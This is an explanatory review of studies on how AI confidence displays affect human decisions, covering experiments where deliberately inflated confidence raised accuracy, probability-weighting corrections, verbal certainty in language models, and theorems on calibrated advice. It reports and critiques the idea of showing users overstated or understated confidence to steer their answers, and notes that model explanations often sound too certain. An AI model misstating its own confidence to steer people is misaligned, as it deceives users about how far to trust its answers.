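For each of the four tasks (art periods, cities, sarcasm and census incomes), Vodrahalli and colleagues recruited 50 adults in the United States and randomly assigned each to the honest display or the bolder one, so about 25 people saw each display. Participants answered the same 32 questions as the people whose responses had trained the behaviour model.

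Accuracy was higher with the bolder display on nearly all the tasks, with gains of about 2 to 6 points depending on the task, according to Stanford HAI. Activation, the share of responses people changed, rose by an average of 3.3 points, well below the 9 points the simulation had predicted for advice that was right 79% of the time. For the American participants alone, the paper reports a statistically significant difference in confidence but not in accuracy.

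The researchers then took the curve unchanged to Britain, with 50 new participants for each of two tasks. Compared with the honest display, the bolder one had these effects:

| Task | Final accuracy | Confidence in the right answer | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | +8.5 points | +0.150 | +10.1 points |
| Cities | +1.7 points | +0.140 | +16.9 points |
| Both | +5.2 points | +0.149 | +14.3 points |

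On a test of 32 questions, 8.5 points is between two and three extra right answers, and 1.7 points is about half an answer. Pooling the American and British data gave a p-value of 0.009 for accuracy and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for confidence. If the display made no difference to accuracy, about nine in every thousand such experiments would still show an accuracy gap at least this large.

The evidence for some gain in accuracy on these tasks is therefore fairly good, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The British figures compare final accuracy between small groups, which can differ in accuracy before anyone sees advice. In a further experiment with paintings, the same researchers divided 100 people among four displays, and the groups' accuracy before advice ranged from 63.2% to 70.3%. A gap of that size could account for much of an 8.5-point difference in final accuracy, or could mask a larger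 effect. The pooled result also gives more weight to the two tasks with the best advice, because 200 of its 300 participants judged paintings or cities.

Vodrahalli and colleagues softened their summary between the preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In the preprint's abstract, they write that they "demonstrate" the benefit of overstated confidence, while in the published abstract they offer "an initial exploration that suggests" it.

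### More confident without being more accurate

The gain in confidence has much stronger statistical support, but it's also much less surprising. Confidence in the right answer runs from −1 (certain of the wrong answer) to 1 (certain of the right one). A marker further along the scale moves people's answers further along it, including the answers of those who already agree with the advice.

Suppose a participant agrees with the AI on 100 paintings, 80 of which the AI gets right. A bolder marker moves each of their answers 10 percentage points closer to certainty, which is 0.2 on this scale. The score rises by 0.2 on 80 paintings and falls by 0.2 on the other 20, so the average rises by 0.12 even though the participant has not switched any answers. The British groups gained 0.149, so this effect could explain most of their gain. The two British tasks fit this explanation, because confidence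 rose almost equally on both, while accuracy rose five times as much on paintings as on cities.

Raising a person's confidence can still help. Someone who feels 65% sure of answers that are right 80% of the time is too cautious and may waste effort double-checking them. For someone who already feels 90% sure of the same answers, raising confidence further makes the estimate less accurate. Confidence in the right answer rises in both cases, so we can't tell from that increase alone whether the person's estimate improved.

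The bonus scheme makes participants' reported confidence even harder to interpret. The bonus depended on a score, which was the average of their slider positions on the same scale from −1 to 1, with wrong answers counted as negative. A score below 0.3 earned nothing, and a higher score earned a bonus of 0.3 times the score, as a share of base pay. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer and right 70% of the time can expect a score of 0.16 and no bonus if they place the slider honestly at 70%. If they drag it to the end every time, they can expect a score of 0.40 and a bonus of 12%. The payment rule therefore rewarded exaggeration, although the instructions in the companion study with the same tasks told people to let the slider reflect their confidence. Participants who wanted the bonus had a reason to welcome any encouragement to move the slider toward the end.

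### Advice that was better than participants knew

All participants read that the AI was right about 80% of the time. In the companion study by Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, a quiz checked that they had taken this in, and anyone who failed it had to go back to the instructions. The figure suited that study. The researchers had shifted half of the markers at random by a fifth of the scale, toward or away from the right answer, partly to keep the advice at or below roughly 80% accuracy. In the tests of the bolder display, the advice on two of the tasks was considerably better than that:

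| Task | People alone | Advice | Advice's lead | Actual minus stated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 90.1% | 26.4 points | +10.1 points |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 16.8 points | +7.5 points |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 5.4 points | −1.9 points |
| Census | 70.1% | 78.1% | 8.0 points | −1.9 points |

Vodrahalli and colleagues noticed that the bolder display helped most on Art and Cities, and suggested that this was because people gain more from listening to better advice. But those are also the tasks where participants had been told too low a figure for the advice's accuracy. Part of the apparent benefit of overconfidence may therefore come from making up for that low figure.

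A rough calculation shows that the correction could be large. Participants had read that the advice was right 80% of the time, which is odds of four to one. On Art it was right 90% of the time, which is odds of nine to one. If participants scaled every marker to fit the 80% figure, the display would have to multiply the odds by 2.25 to undo the error on Art. That corresponds to α = 1 and β = 0.81, not far from the β of 1 in the example above. On Sarcasm and Census, the same calculation gives a very slight reduction.

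Other experiments confirm that a stated accuracy affects how much people rely on a model. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) found that it affected how often people revised their predictions to match the model's. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that stated and observed accuracy generally influence people's willingness to follow a model more than its displayed confidence does. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), a lie-detection experiment, participants relied less on an AI when they learned that it was less accurate than they had expected, and about as much as before when its accuracy matched their expectations. An understated accuracy of 80% could therefore well have made people rely less on the AI for Art and Cities.

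Confidence may also have been miscalibrated on individual tasks, which the expected calibration error of 0.074 would not show because it covers all four together. The marker's average position, counted as negative when the advice was wrong, was similar on all four tasks, but the advice was right much more often on paintings than on sarcasm. The markers for paintings were therefore probably less confident than the advice's accuracy warranted. If so, some of the confidence added on the Art task would have made the display more accurate.

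It is unknown how much of the gain came from understating the AI's accuracy, because all participants read the same figure. The simulation at 79%, where stated and actual accuracy almost match, comes closest to avoiding this problem, and it predicted a gain of about 2 points. A direct test would tell half of the participants on Art that the advice was right 90% of the time and compare both displays within each half. A bolder display may help less once people know how accurate the AI is, since more confident advice did not significantly raise activation in the companion study when the advice was described as 95% accurate.

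### A marker that never moves

In the experiment with 100 people and four displays, Vodrahalli and colleagues tested the honest display, the optimised curve and two flat displays. The flat displays showed the AI's choice of period with the same confidence every time. One put the marker halfway between the middle and the end of the scale, equivalent to 75%, and the other put it almost at the end, equivalent to 97.5%.

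Because the groups had started out unequal, the researchers sorted responses by the person's first answer, calculated the improvement for each starting point and averaged across them:

| Display | People | Accuracy before and after advice | Adjusted gain in accuracy | Adjusted gain in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 25 | 69.0% → 79.2% | 19.0 points | 0.19 |
| Optimised curve | 28 | 69.9% → 82.7% | 28.5 points | 0.39 |
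| Always 75% | 23 | 63.2% → 79.8% | 26.5 points | 0.29 |
| Always 97.5% | 24 | 70.3% → 81.5% | 29.1 points | 0.39 |

The adjusted gains are much larger than the raw ones because the method gives rare starting points, such as near-certainty in the wrong period, as much weight as common ones. Each group had so few people that small differences between displays could easily be due to chance. Still, a marker that carried no information about which advice was more reliable did as well as the optimised curve. Vodrahalli and colleagues prefer the curve because it led more people to change their responses, but that is only useful if the changes lead to better answers.

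The result for the flat 75% display is especially hard to reconcile with the claim that overconfidence helps. The advice on paintings was right 90% of the time, so a constant 75% understated its accuracy, yet participants still appear to have gained more than with the honest display. They may have just needed a clear recommendation. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that their best strategy was to copy every answer, which would have given 90% accuracy. No group came close to that, so any display that led a group to copy more would have raised the group's score. Stanford HAI explains the main results in much the same way, saying that the AI performed better than its users, who relied too little on its advice when the displayed confidence was accurate.

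### Where the advice came from

The "AI" in these experiments was the average first answer of an earlier group of participants. Vodrahalli and colleagues used this average because their question sets were small and designed for people rather than for training a model, and because it tied the advice's confidence to the question's difficulty.

Using averaged human answers as advice also limited the damage that bad advice could do, because such an average is usually wrong only when most people are wrong. If 60% of the earlier group mistook a Baroque painting for a Romantic one, roughly 60% of new participants will make the same mistake before they see any advice, so overstated confidence can't turn their answers from right to wrong. An image classifier may fail on a painting that nearly everyone recognises, perhaps because of an odd crop or a poor photograph, and overstating its confidence would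 then put far more right answers at risk. Every task in the experiments did include some questions on which the marker pointed the wrong way, but people found most of these questions hard too.

Participants also never learned whether an answer was right, so the single session measured only their first reaction to an inflated number. On Art, feedback might have shown them that the AI deserved more trust than they had been told, and the honest display would then have worked better. On Sarcasm, it might have shown them that the AI was wrong too often when the marker was near the end of the scale. Li and Steyvers found that people can learn to compensate for an AI whose confidence is consistently too high or too low. Over time, this would cancel some of the curve's effect.

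Vodrahalli and colleagues list as a limitation that their AI outperformed its users, and leave open whether calibrated advice is better in other conditions. Later experiments suggest that it can be. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy rose by 7.2 points when an AI that was right 70% of the time showed an average confidence of 80%, compared with 11.9 points when its confidence was calibrated. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) also found harm from miscalibrated confidence, in a study of logic puzzles.

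### When a bolder number helps

Whether inflating the AI's displayed confidence helps depends on how accurate the person's own answers are in the cases where the display changes their mind. Suppose two people each judge the same 100 paintings and report being 80% sure of every answer. Anna is overconfident and gets 65 right, while Ben is underconfident and gets 85 right. Both copy the AI's answer if its displayed confidence is above 80% and otherwise keep their own. Before any inflation, the AI's confidence is 75% for each painting.

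| | Display shows 75% | Display shows 85% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Keeps own answers, 65 right | Copies the AI, 75 right | +10 |
| Ben | Keeps own answers, 85 right | Copies the AI, 75 right | −10 |

The 85% display misstates the AI's accuracy by the same amount for Anna and Ben, but it helps Anna because her own answers are worse than the advice and hurts Ben because his are better. People's stated confidence determines whether the display can change their answers, but whether it should depends on their actual accuracy. In a group with equal numbers of Annas and Bens, the bolder display would not change average accuracy, so anyone looking only at the average would miss that half the members had each lost ten correct answers.

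To affect people's answers, the change in confidence must also cross the point at which they switch to the AI's answer. Raising it from 60% to 75% would leave both Anna and Ben with their own answers, and raising it from 82% to 90% would leave them both copying the AI. This may be why the fitted curve jumps at the midpoint, since slightly raising the confidence shown with weak advice would still not change most people's answers.

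On average, participants in the 2022 experiments resembled Anna more than Ben, because they were less accurate than the advice on every task. Some individuals, and many people on particular questions, would have resembled Ben. The curve did not distinguish these cases from the rest because it did not take a person's first answer into account.

### When the number should be lower

Vodrahalli and colleagues also worked out the ideal display when it can depend on the person's first answer. They assumed that people either keep their own answer or adopt the displayed one exactly, and that the designer knows how often the person and the AI are right at each level of confidence. For each combination of the person's first answer and the AI's unadjusted estimate, they looked for the smallest change to the display that would lower the log loss of the final answer.

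One of their cases, which calls for an underconfident display, is a hypothetical person whose stated probability r for one answer, say Baroque, corresponds to a true probability of r². When this person puts the chance of Baroque at 80%, the real chance is 64%, so they are overconfident. When they put it at 30%, the real chance is 9%, so they feel 70% sure that the painting is Romantic but are right 91% of the time.

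Suppose the AI's honest estimate in this second situation is 80%. Because 80% is higher than the person's 70%, the person switches to the AI's answer, and their accuracy drops from 91% to 80%. Displaying 69% would lead them to keep their own answer and avoid that eleven-point loss. When the same person is 80% confident that the answer is Baroque, an AI with an honest estimate of 70% should display slightly more than 80%, so that the person gives up an answer that is right only 64% of the time. The best confidence to display can therefore be below or above the AI's honest estimate, even for the same user.

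In another case, the person judges their own accuracy correctly but overvalues their own opinion, and follows the AI only if it appears at least ten points more confident than they are. If they are 70% sure and the AI's honest estimate is 76%, the display should show just over 80%. When the honest estimate is below 55%, the display should not be changed, even for someone with no idea of the answer. To move a person who is at 50%, the display must show 60%, which the person then adopts as their own belief. If the true figure is 52%, their log loss rises from 0.693 to 0.705, because the harm from believing an inflated number outweighs the benefit of a slightly better answer. The harm and benefit are equal at 55%. Judged by accuracy alone, even the 52% advice would be worth inflating, so how much inflation is justified depends on the loss function.

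These calculations require knowledge that designers rarely have, and they describe a display that adapts to each user's first answer. Vodrahalli and colleagues used the same curve for everyone when they tested it on people. Nalisnick and colleagues say the 2022 study found that people did better when confidence was skewed toward under- or overconfidence, but the argument for deliberate underconfidence comes from this theoretical analysis rather than from the main experiments.

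Even the ideal display depends on a calibrated estimate. If an AI's raw scores are miscalibrated, Vodrahalli and colleagues would calibrate them first, then adjust the result for the user. Without the calibrated estimate, a designer can't tell whether a person would do better to follow the advice or ignore it.

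## Correcting for the way people misread probabilities

The bolder display in the painting study was chosen for the answers it would produce. Another approach is to show the number that people will interpret as the honest estimate. If people interpret a displayed q as f(q), the designer solves f(q) = honest estimate for q. Anna and Ben, the overconfident and underconfident judges from the previous section, would see the same corrected number, because the calculation ignores how good the user's own answers are.

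### Inverting the weighting function

Nizri and colleagues took f from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose between risky options. Its weighting function converts a stated probability p into the weight that p carries in a person's choices:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. As γ falls, low probabilities weigh more than they should and high ones less.

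In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted this formula to the choices 25 graduate students made between gambles and sure sums of money. The median student valued a 95% chance of winning $100 at $78 and a 5% chance at $14. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, the value for American respondents in *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017), which surveyed risk preferences in 53 countries.

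With γ at 0.71, a displayed 80% gets a weight of 0.68, a displayed 90% gets 0.79 and a displayed 10% gets 0.17. To give an unadjusted confidence of 80% a weight of 0.80, the screen has to show 91%. With the γ of 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman found for gains, it would have to show 95%.

The weighting function has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

w⁻¹(p) ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

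The researchers report an average error of just under one percentage point, but the error is larger for high probabilities. The approximation turns an honest 80% into 94% instead of 91%, and under their model people would read 94% as about 85%. For honest estimates above about 91%, it returns values over 100%, which a display would have to cap.

The weighting function is also least certain at the extremes. Tversky and Kahneman considered it a reasonably good fit for probabilities between 5% and 95%. With γ at 0.71, any unadjusted estimate above 86% has to be displayed as more than 95%, which is outside that range.

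### Rain forecasts and loan approvals

Nizri and colleagues tested the correction on American crowdworkers, 150 of whom saw rain forecasts and 175 of whom saw predictions about loans. Each person saw 20 cases with one of five displays:

- the raw scores of a neural network
- the calibrated scores
- the calibrated scores with the prospect-theory correction
- the raw scores with the same correction
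- corrected numbers paired with randomly chosen outcomes, as a control

In the rain task, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel it. They then saw whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7. In the loan task, they played a bank officer. They read about the borrower, rated how likely they were to approve the loan, saw the predicted chance of repayment and could then revise their rating.

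For each participant, the researchers calculated the correlation between the predictions and the ratings. The average correlation was highest for the calibrated and corrected display in both tasks. The difference from every other display was statistically significant, except for the corrected raw scores in the loan task. Calibration alone made almost no difference; the correlation was marginally higher for rain and slightly lower for loans. This may be because the raw scores were already fairly accurate in both tasks, with an expected calibration error of only 0.064 for loans, so calibration changed the displayed numbers little. Reported trust did not differ significantly among the four displays with real outcomes.

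### Why a higher correlation is not higher accuracy

Correlation measures how consistently ratings rise with the forecasts, not whether the ratings are at the right level. Suppose two people see forecasts of 20%, 50% and 80%. One rates their willingness to cancel at 1, 2 and 3, and the other at 3, 4 and 5. Both sets of ratings correlate perfectly with the forecasts, although the second person is much more willing to cancel at every forecast. The correction is meant to fix the level, so that people read 80% as 80%, and a higher correlation does not show that it did.

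Correcting for the way people misread probabilities should hardly affect the correlation. For unadjusted forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation between the forecasts and the weights prospect theory assigns them is already 0.998, so most of the improvement must have come from something else.

A likely source is the wider range of numbers on the screen. After exact correction, those five forecasts run from about 5% to 97%. If a person's ratings also vary randomly, larger differences between forecasts are easier to detect in those ratings. With random variation of 20 percentage points (one standard deviation), the correction would raise the correlation in this example from 0.73 to 0.82. Another display that stretched the numbers by a similar amount might have done as well, even if people read probabilities perfectly, but the experiment did not include one. The random-outcome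 control had a significantly lower correlation, which shows that people respond less to extreme numbers unrelated to what happens, but not that the prospect-theory curve is better than other ways of making real forecasts more extreme.

Only the loan task could measure accuracy, because in the rain task, whether to cancel at a 40% chance of rain depends on how much rain would spoil the activity. Participants in the loan task gained 10 cents for a correct rating of 1 or 5 and 5 cents for a correct 2 or 4, and lost the same amounts when they were wrong. The calibrated model was right on 80.6% of loans, so someone who always gave the extreme rating it favoured could expect to earn about $1.20 over 20 loans. The average bonus was only $0.31, although this includes the group with random outcomes. Participants could probably have earned more by following the model more closely, and the corrected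 display may have helped them do so. But Nizri and colleagues report the bonus only as an average over all participants, so the effect of each display on earnings is unknown.

### Weights from gambles and beliefs about forecasts

Someone who values a 95% chance of $100 at $78 may know that the chance is 95%, not 78%, but dislike the risk of leaving with nothing. The weights in prospect theory describe choices, which reflect people's attitudes to risk as well as their beliefs.

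Treating these weights as beliefs leads to contradictions. With γ at 0.71, if the system estimates a 50% chance of rain, the display shows 56%. The chance of a dry day is also 50%, so it too would be displayed as 56%. The display would also show rain as more likely than not when the system's estimate was between 46% and 50%.

There is some evidence that people misperceive probabilities even when they are not gambling. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function in Human Representation* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 86 people who judged what percentage of the dots on a screen were a certain colour. Their judgements had the same general pattern, too high for small percentages and too low for large ones. This supports the idea of a perceptual error, but estimating a proportion from dots is harder than reading "80%" on a screen.

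The pattern also varies between people and situations. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty Underlies the Distortion*, most of the 22 participants showed it in a similar task, but a few showed the opposite, and the usual correction would make their errors worse. Tong and colleagues explain the distortion as a combination of noisy perception and expectations about which proportions are likely. In a new experiment where the proportions clustered around two values, the expectations they inferred from people's answers shifted to match. If people read printed probabilities the same way, a correction that pushes displayed numbers toward the extremes could lead users to expect extreme numbers, and the curve the designer measured beforehand would no longer apply.

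People also choose differently when they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* gives the example of a choice between £1 for certain and a 10% chance of £10. Most people who read a description of the options take the gamble, while most who learn the odds by sampling outcomes take the £1. *Experience and rationality under risk* cautions that this kind of reversal need not mean that people weight probabilities differently, since they may have seen few outcomes or given too much weight to recent ones. Either way, a weighting curve fitted to described gambles may not predict the choices of someone who has watched a forecasting system for months.

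### Two readers, two opposite corrections

A designer can also invert the linear-in-log-odds (LLO) model, using the average starting intercept of 0.60 and slope of 0.69 from the dot experiment by Li and Steyvers. To convey a confidence of 80%, which has log-odds of 1.39, the designer would display log-odds of (1.39 − 0.60)/0.69, or about 1.14, which is 76%.

The prospect-theory correction therefore raises an honest 80% to 91%, while the LLO correction lowers it to 76%. Using the wrong one makes the reader's error larger than if the designer had left the number alone:

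| Display for an honest 80% | Prospect-theory reader takes it as | LLO reader takes it as |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, unadjusted | 68% | 83% |
| 91% | 80% | 90% |
| 76% | 65% | 80% |

The two models agree on the direction of the correction at the ends of the scale. Both call for a lower number when the honest estimate is below about 39% and a higher one when it is above about 87%. Between those points they disagree, and an AI that recommends the likelier of two answers always has an honest confidence of at least 50%. The disagreement therefore covers most of the range that such a system would use:

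| Honest estimate | Exact inverse of w | Approximation by Nizri and colleagues | Inverse of the LLO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 71% | 43% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 95% | 99% | 100.7% | 97% |

The LLO correction would be hard to use for 60%, which it would display as 43%, because an AI that recommends "Baroque" with 43% confidence appears to be recommending Romanticism. Yet even a displayed 50% would lead this reader to overestimate the AI's confidence.

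The LLO values come from a task closer to AI advice, in which participants judged whether an AI was right instead of choosing between gambles. But these values describe an average starting point, and individuals varied widely around it. Nizri and colleagues suggest estimating γ separately for each domain or group of users, which would help if users differ only in how strongly they underrate high probabilities. It would not detect users who overrate a displayed 80%, because the weighting function underweights 80% for every γ below 1. A designer would need to measure how people read the display in the task itself, with a model that allows for both overrating and underrating.

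### Matching words to confidence

Chatbots usually express certainty in words, which people can misread just as they misread numbers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how confident three older language models were in their answers with how confident people were in those answers. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. The researchers calculated each model's internal confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, or to the statement that its own answer was true.

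The main experiments had 301 participants, who each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and estimated the probability that it was right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. Some participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The rest read explanations that the researchers had prompted the models to write at three lengths and with low, medium or high certainty, using phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure".

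People who read the ordinary explanations greatly overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers. They were also only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal confidence separated them fairly well. More certain wording raised people's confidence, so Steyvers and colleagues asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. To find out, they took the existing responses and kept only those in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence on that question. For GPT-3.5, they counted "not sure" as a match when the model's confidence was up to 65%, "somewhat sure" between 65% and 75%, and "sure" above that.

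In this table, a lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, and so is a higher AUC:

| | GPT-3.5 ECE | GPT-3.5 AUC | PaLM 2 ECE | PaLM 2 AUC | GPT-4o ECE | GPT-4o AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's internal confidence | 0.104 | 0.751 | 0.154 | 0.746 | 0.141 | 0.781 |
| People, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.589 | 0.291 | 0.602 | 0.165 | 0.593 |
| People, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.694 | 0.225 | 0.652 | 0.111 | 0.689 |

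Matched wording improved both measures for all three models. It could raise the AUC of people's judgements because it gave them information that the usual explanations left out. This differs from inflating a calibrated number, because the usual explanations sounded too certain and the matched wording brought people's impressions closer to the model's own estimate.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the researchers chose the best cut-offs and measured the improvement on the same responses. But the ECE and AUC averaged over all the cut-offs they tried for GPT-3.5 were 0.203 and 0.649, still better than with ordinary explanations.

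Length could also account for the improvement, since many of the matched explanations were short, and people trusted longer explanations more without becoming better at spotting errors. A supplementary experiment with 81 people makes this less likely. The models rewrote their ordinary explanations to sound more or less certain, without deliberately changing the length, and matched wording again improved both measures for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

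Matched wording helped participants judge the AI's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right on 33% of questions, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Someone who could look up the answer or ask an expert might have gained more from a warning that the model was unsure.

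Even wording that readers understand perfectly is only as informative as the model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the AUC of language models' confidence at about 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In a simulation with an AUC of 0.71, withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also withheld 52% of the correct answers.

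## Why calibrated confidence can mislead a rational decision-maker

The adjustments described so far compensate for people's errors, such as giving advice too little weight or misreading the displayed confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez identified a problem that remains even when people make neither error, because it arises from information that only the person has.

### A sensible rule for combining two opinions

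The theory covers yes-or-no decisions about yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether to give a drug to a patient who may or may not benefit from it. The AI has some of the patient's data, such as blood-test results, and the doctor has information that the AI lacks, such as the findings of a physical examination. The doctor first forms a confidence H that the drug would help. The AI then displays its own confidence, B, and the doctor decides based on H and B.

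A decision policy is monotone if it never becomes less favourable to treatment when H or B rises. A doctor with a monotone policy who treats when both numbers are 70% would also treat when both are 80%, all else being equal. "Treat whenever the AI shows more than 50%" and "treat whenever the average of the two numbers is above 60%" are both monotone. Treating at 60% but not at 80% is not monotone, and it seems unreasonable because the drug helps more often at a calibrated 80%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore assume that a rational person's policy is monotone. The policy can also depend on other factors, such as a shortage of beds, as long as it is monotone when those factors stay fixed.

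### Four kinds of patient

Imagine a drug that treats one particular disease. A blood marker, which the AI can detect, and a symptom, which only the doctor notices, each point to this disease. Patients with both usually have a different disease, which the drug does not treat. The doctor's confidence is high for patients with the symptom and low for the rest. The AI shows 60% for patients with the marker and 40% for the rest. The four kinds of patient are equally common:

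| Symptom | Marker | Doctor's confidence | AI shows | True chance that the drug helps | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Low | 40% | 10% | Don't treat |
| Yes | No | High | 40% | 70% | Treat |
| No | Yes | Low | 60% | 90% | Treat |
| Yes | Yes | High | 60% | 30% | Don't treat |

The AI is perfectly calibrated. Among patients for whom it shows 40% confidence that the drug will help, the drug helps 10% of one half and 70% of the other, which averages 40%. Among patients for whom it shows 60% confidence, the drug helps 90% of one half and 30% of the other, which averages 60%.

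The best decisions are right for 90%, 70%, 90% and 70% of the four groups, or 80% overall. But they don't form a monotone policy. When the AI shows 60%, the doctor would have to treat the patients they feel pessimistic about and turn away the ones they feel optimistic about. Only six monotone policies are possible here:

| Monotone policy | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Treat unless the doctor's confidence is low and the AI shows 40% | 70% |
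| Treat whenever the AI shows 60% | 60% |
| Treat whenever the doctor's confidence is high | 50% |
| Treat everyone | 50% |
| Treat no one | 50% |
| Treat only if the doctor's confidence is high and the AI shows 60% | 40% |

The policy that looks most cautious, treating only when both opinions are favourable, is the worst. Even the best monotone policy treats the patients with both signs, although the drug helps only 30% of them. The AI's confidence is still useful, since the doctor alone would do no better than chance. It misleads only in that no sensible-looking way of using it achieves more than 70% accuracy.

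In this example, the doctor's confidence is uninformative by itself because the drug helps half of the patients at either confidence level. But the problem can also arise when the doctor's confidence is informative. If the drug helped 80% of patients with only the marker and 40% of patients with both signs, the AI would still be calibrated, and the drug would help 55% of the patients the doctor felt optimistic about and 45% of the others. The best policy would be right 75% of the time, compared with 70% for the best monotone policy.

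### The impossibility theorem

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that there are infinitely many situations in which the AI is perfectly calibrated and the outcome is never less likely when the person is more confident, yet every monotone policy does worse than the best policy.

Calibrated confidence can mislead because calibration is an average over all cases with the same displayed confidence. Among cases where the decision-maker has a particular level of confidence, the true probability can differ from the displayed one, and can even fall as the displayed one rises. For example, among patients with a certain symptom, a drug might help 70% when the AI shows a 40% chance that it will help, but only 30% when the AI shows 60%.

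A better model would not necessarily help. The theorem still holds when B is the exact probability of the outcome given all of the AI's inputs. In the example, 40% and 60% are the best estimates for an AI whose only input is the marker, so more training data would not change them.

A reversal of this kind does harm only if it crosses the cut-off for acting, which depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes:

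cut-off = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed treatment)

If treating someone needlessly is as bad as failing to treat someone who would benefit, the cut-off is 50%, and the fall from 90% to 30% crosses it. If failing to treat is four times as bad, the cut-off is 20%. The best policy is then to treat everyone except the patients with neither sign, which is monotone. The same display, shown for the same patients, can therefore mislead one doctor and work well for another with different priorities. The theorem proves that harmful reversals can occur, but doesn't measure how common they are.

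### What counts as rational

A doctor who knew the true chances in the table could follow the best policy, even if it looked odd. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) defines a rational decision-maker in this stronger sense, as someone who knows the process that generates the data and maximises their expected payoff. Ordinary calibrated confidence does not mislead such a person.

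An AI's confidence may be worth more to people who have their own information than to someone who has none. Amin and colleagues define an AI's marginal value as how much it can improve the decisions of a person who already has their own evidence and uses everything optimally. They prove that this marginal value can be any multiple of the AI's value on its own. In the example, the AI's number raises accuracy from 50% to 60% for someone who knows nothing else about the patient, and from 50% to 80% for a doctor who has examined the patient and knows the table. A monotone doctor gains 20 of those 30 percentage points.

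The theorem therefore assumes a weaker kind of rationality, in which people respond consistently to each number but do not know how the two sources of evidence interact. This assumption is realistic for most users, because learning the interaction requires seeing outcomes for every combination of H and B.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, examine how much such ignorance costs. In their basic model, a person predicts a quantity and knows how reliable their own predictions are, but not how closely the AI's predictions track the truth. If the person knew this too, they could benefit from any AI whose predictions were not completely redundant. Without that knowledge, they can be sure of a benefit only if

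γ < δ(1 − ρ²)

Here γ is the largest possible covariance between the person's errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest possible covariance between the AI's predictions and the truth, and ρ is the correlation between the person's own predictions and the truth. γ can be up to 64% of δ if ρ is 0.6, but only 19% if ρ is 0.9, so the limit on shared errors is stricter for more skilled people. Byun and Wilder found that the errors of people and language models were positively correlated on forecasting and social-science benchmarks, which makes a guaranteed benefit harder to achieve.

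Training people to be calibrated would not solve the problem either. In the following ten cases, both the doctor and the AI are perfectly calibrated:

| Doctor's confidence | AI shows | Patients | Patients the drug helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 4 | 2 |

With a cut-off of 50%, the doctor and the AI would each make seven right decisions alone. They disagree about two patients, and averaging their probabilities gives 60% for each, so both patients receive the drug. It helps neither of them, and the number of right decisions falls to six. Following either the doctor or the AI, whichever is more certain, has the same result.

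Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes or no will, in some situations, do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Such a rule can safely switch to the other party only when that party is completely certain, because a calibrated 100% is always right. Switching at a displayed 95% is not safe, because that figure may be far from calibrated once the person's opinion is taken into account. Peng and colleagues find that combining the predictions can work if they are independent, or if someone learns from data how the two jointly relate to outcomes. Designers usually can't ensure independence, but they can collect data.

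### Human-alignment and its violations

Human-alignment rules out reversals like those in the drug example, where the true chance falls as the person's or the AI's confidence rises. The maximum alignment error (MAE) is the largest violation:

MAE = max [P(Y = 1 | H = h, B = b) − P(Y = 1 | H = h′, B = b′)], over all pairs with h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′

The MAE is the largest drop in the true chance from one group of cases to another about which the person and the AI are both at least as confident. In the drug example, when the AI displays 60%, the true chance falls from 90% where the person's confidence is low to 30% where it is high, a drop of 0.6. For patients with the symptom, the true chance falls from 70% when the AI displays 40% to 30% when it displays 60%, a drop of 0.4. The MAE is the larger drop, 0.6.

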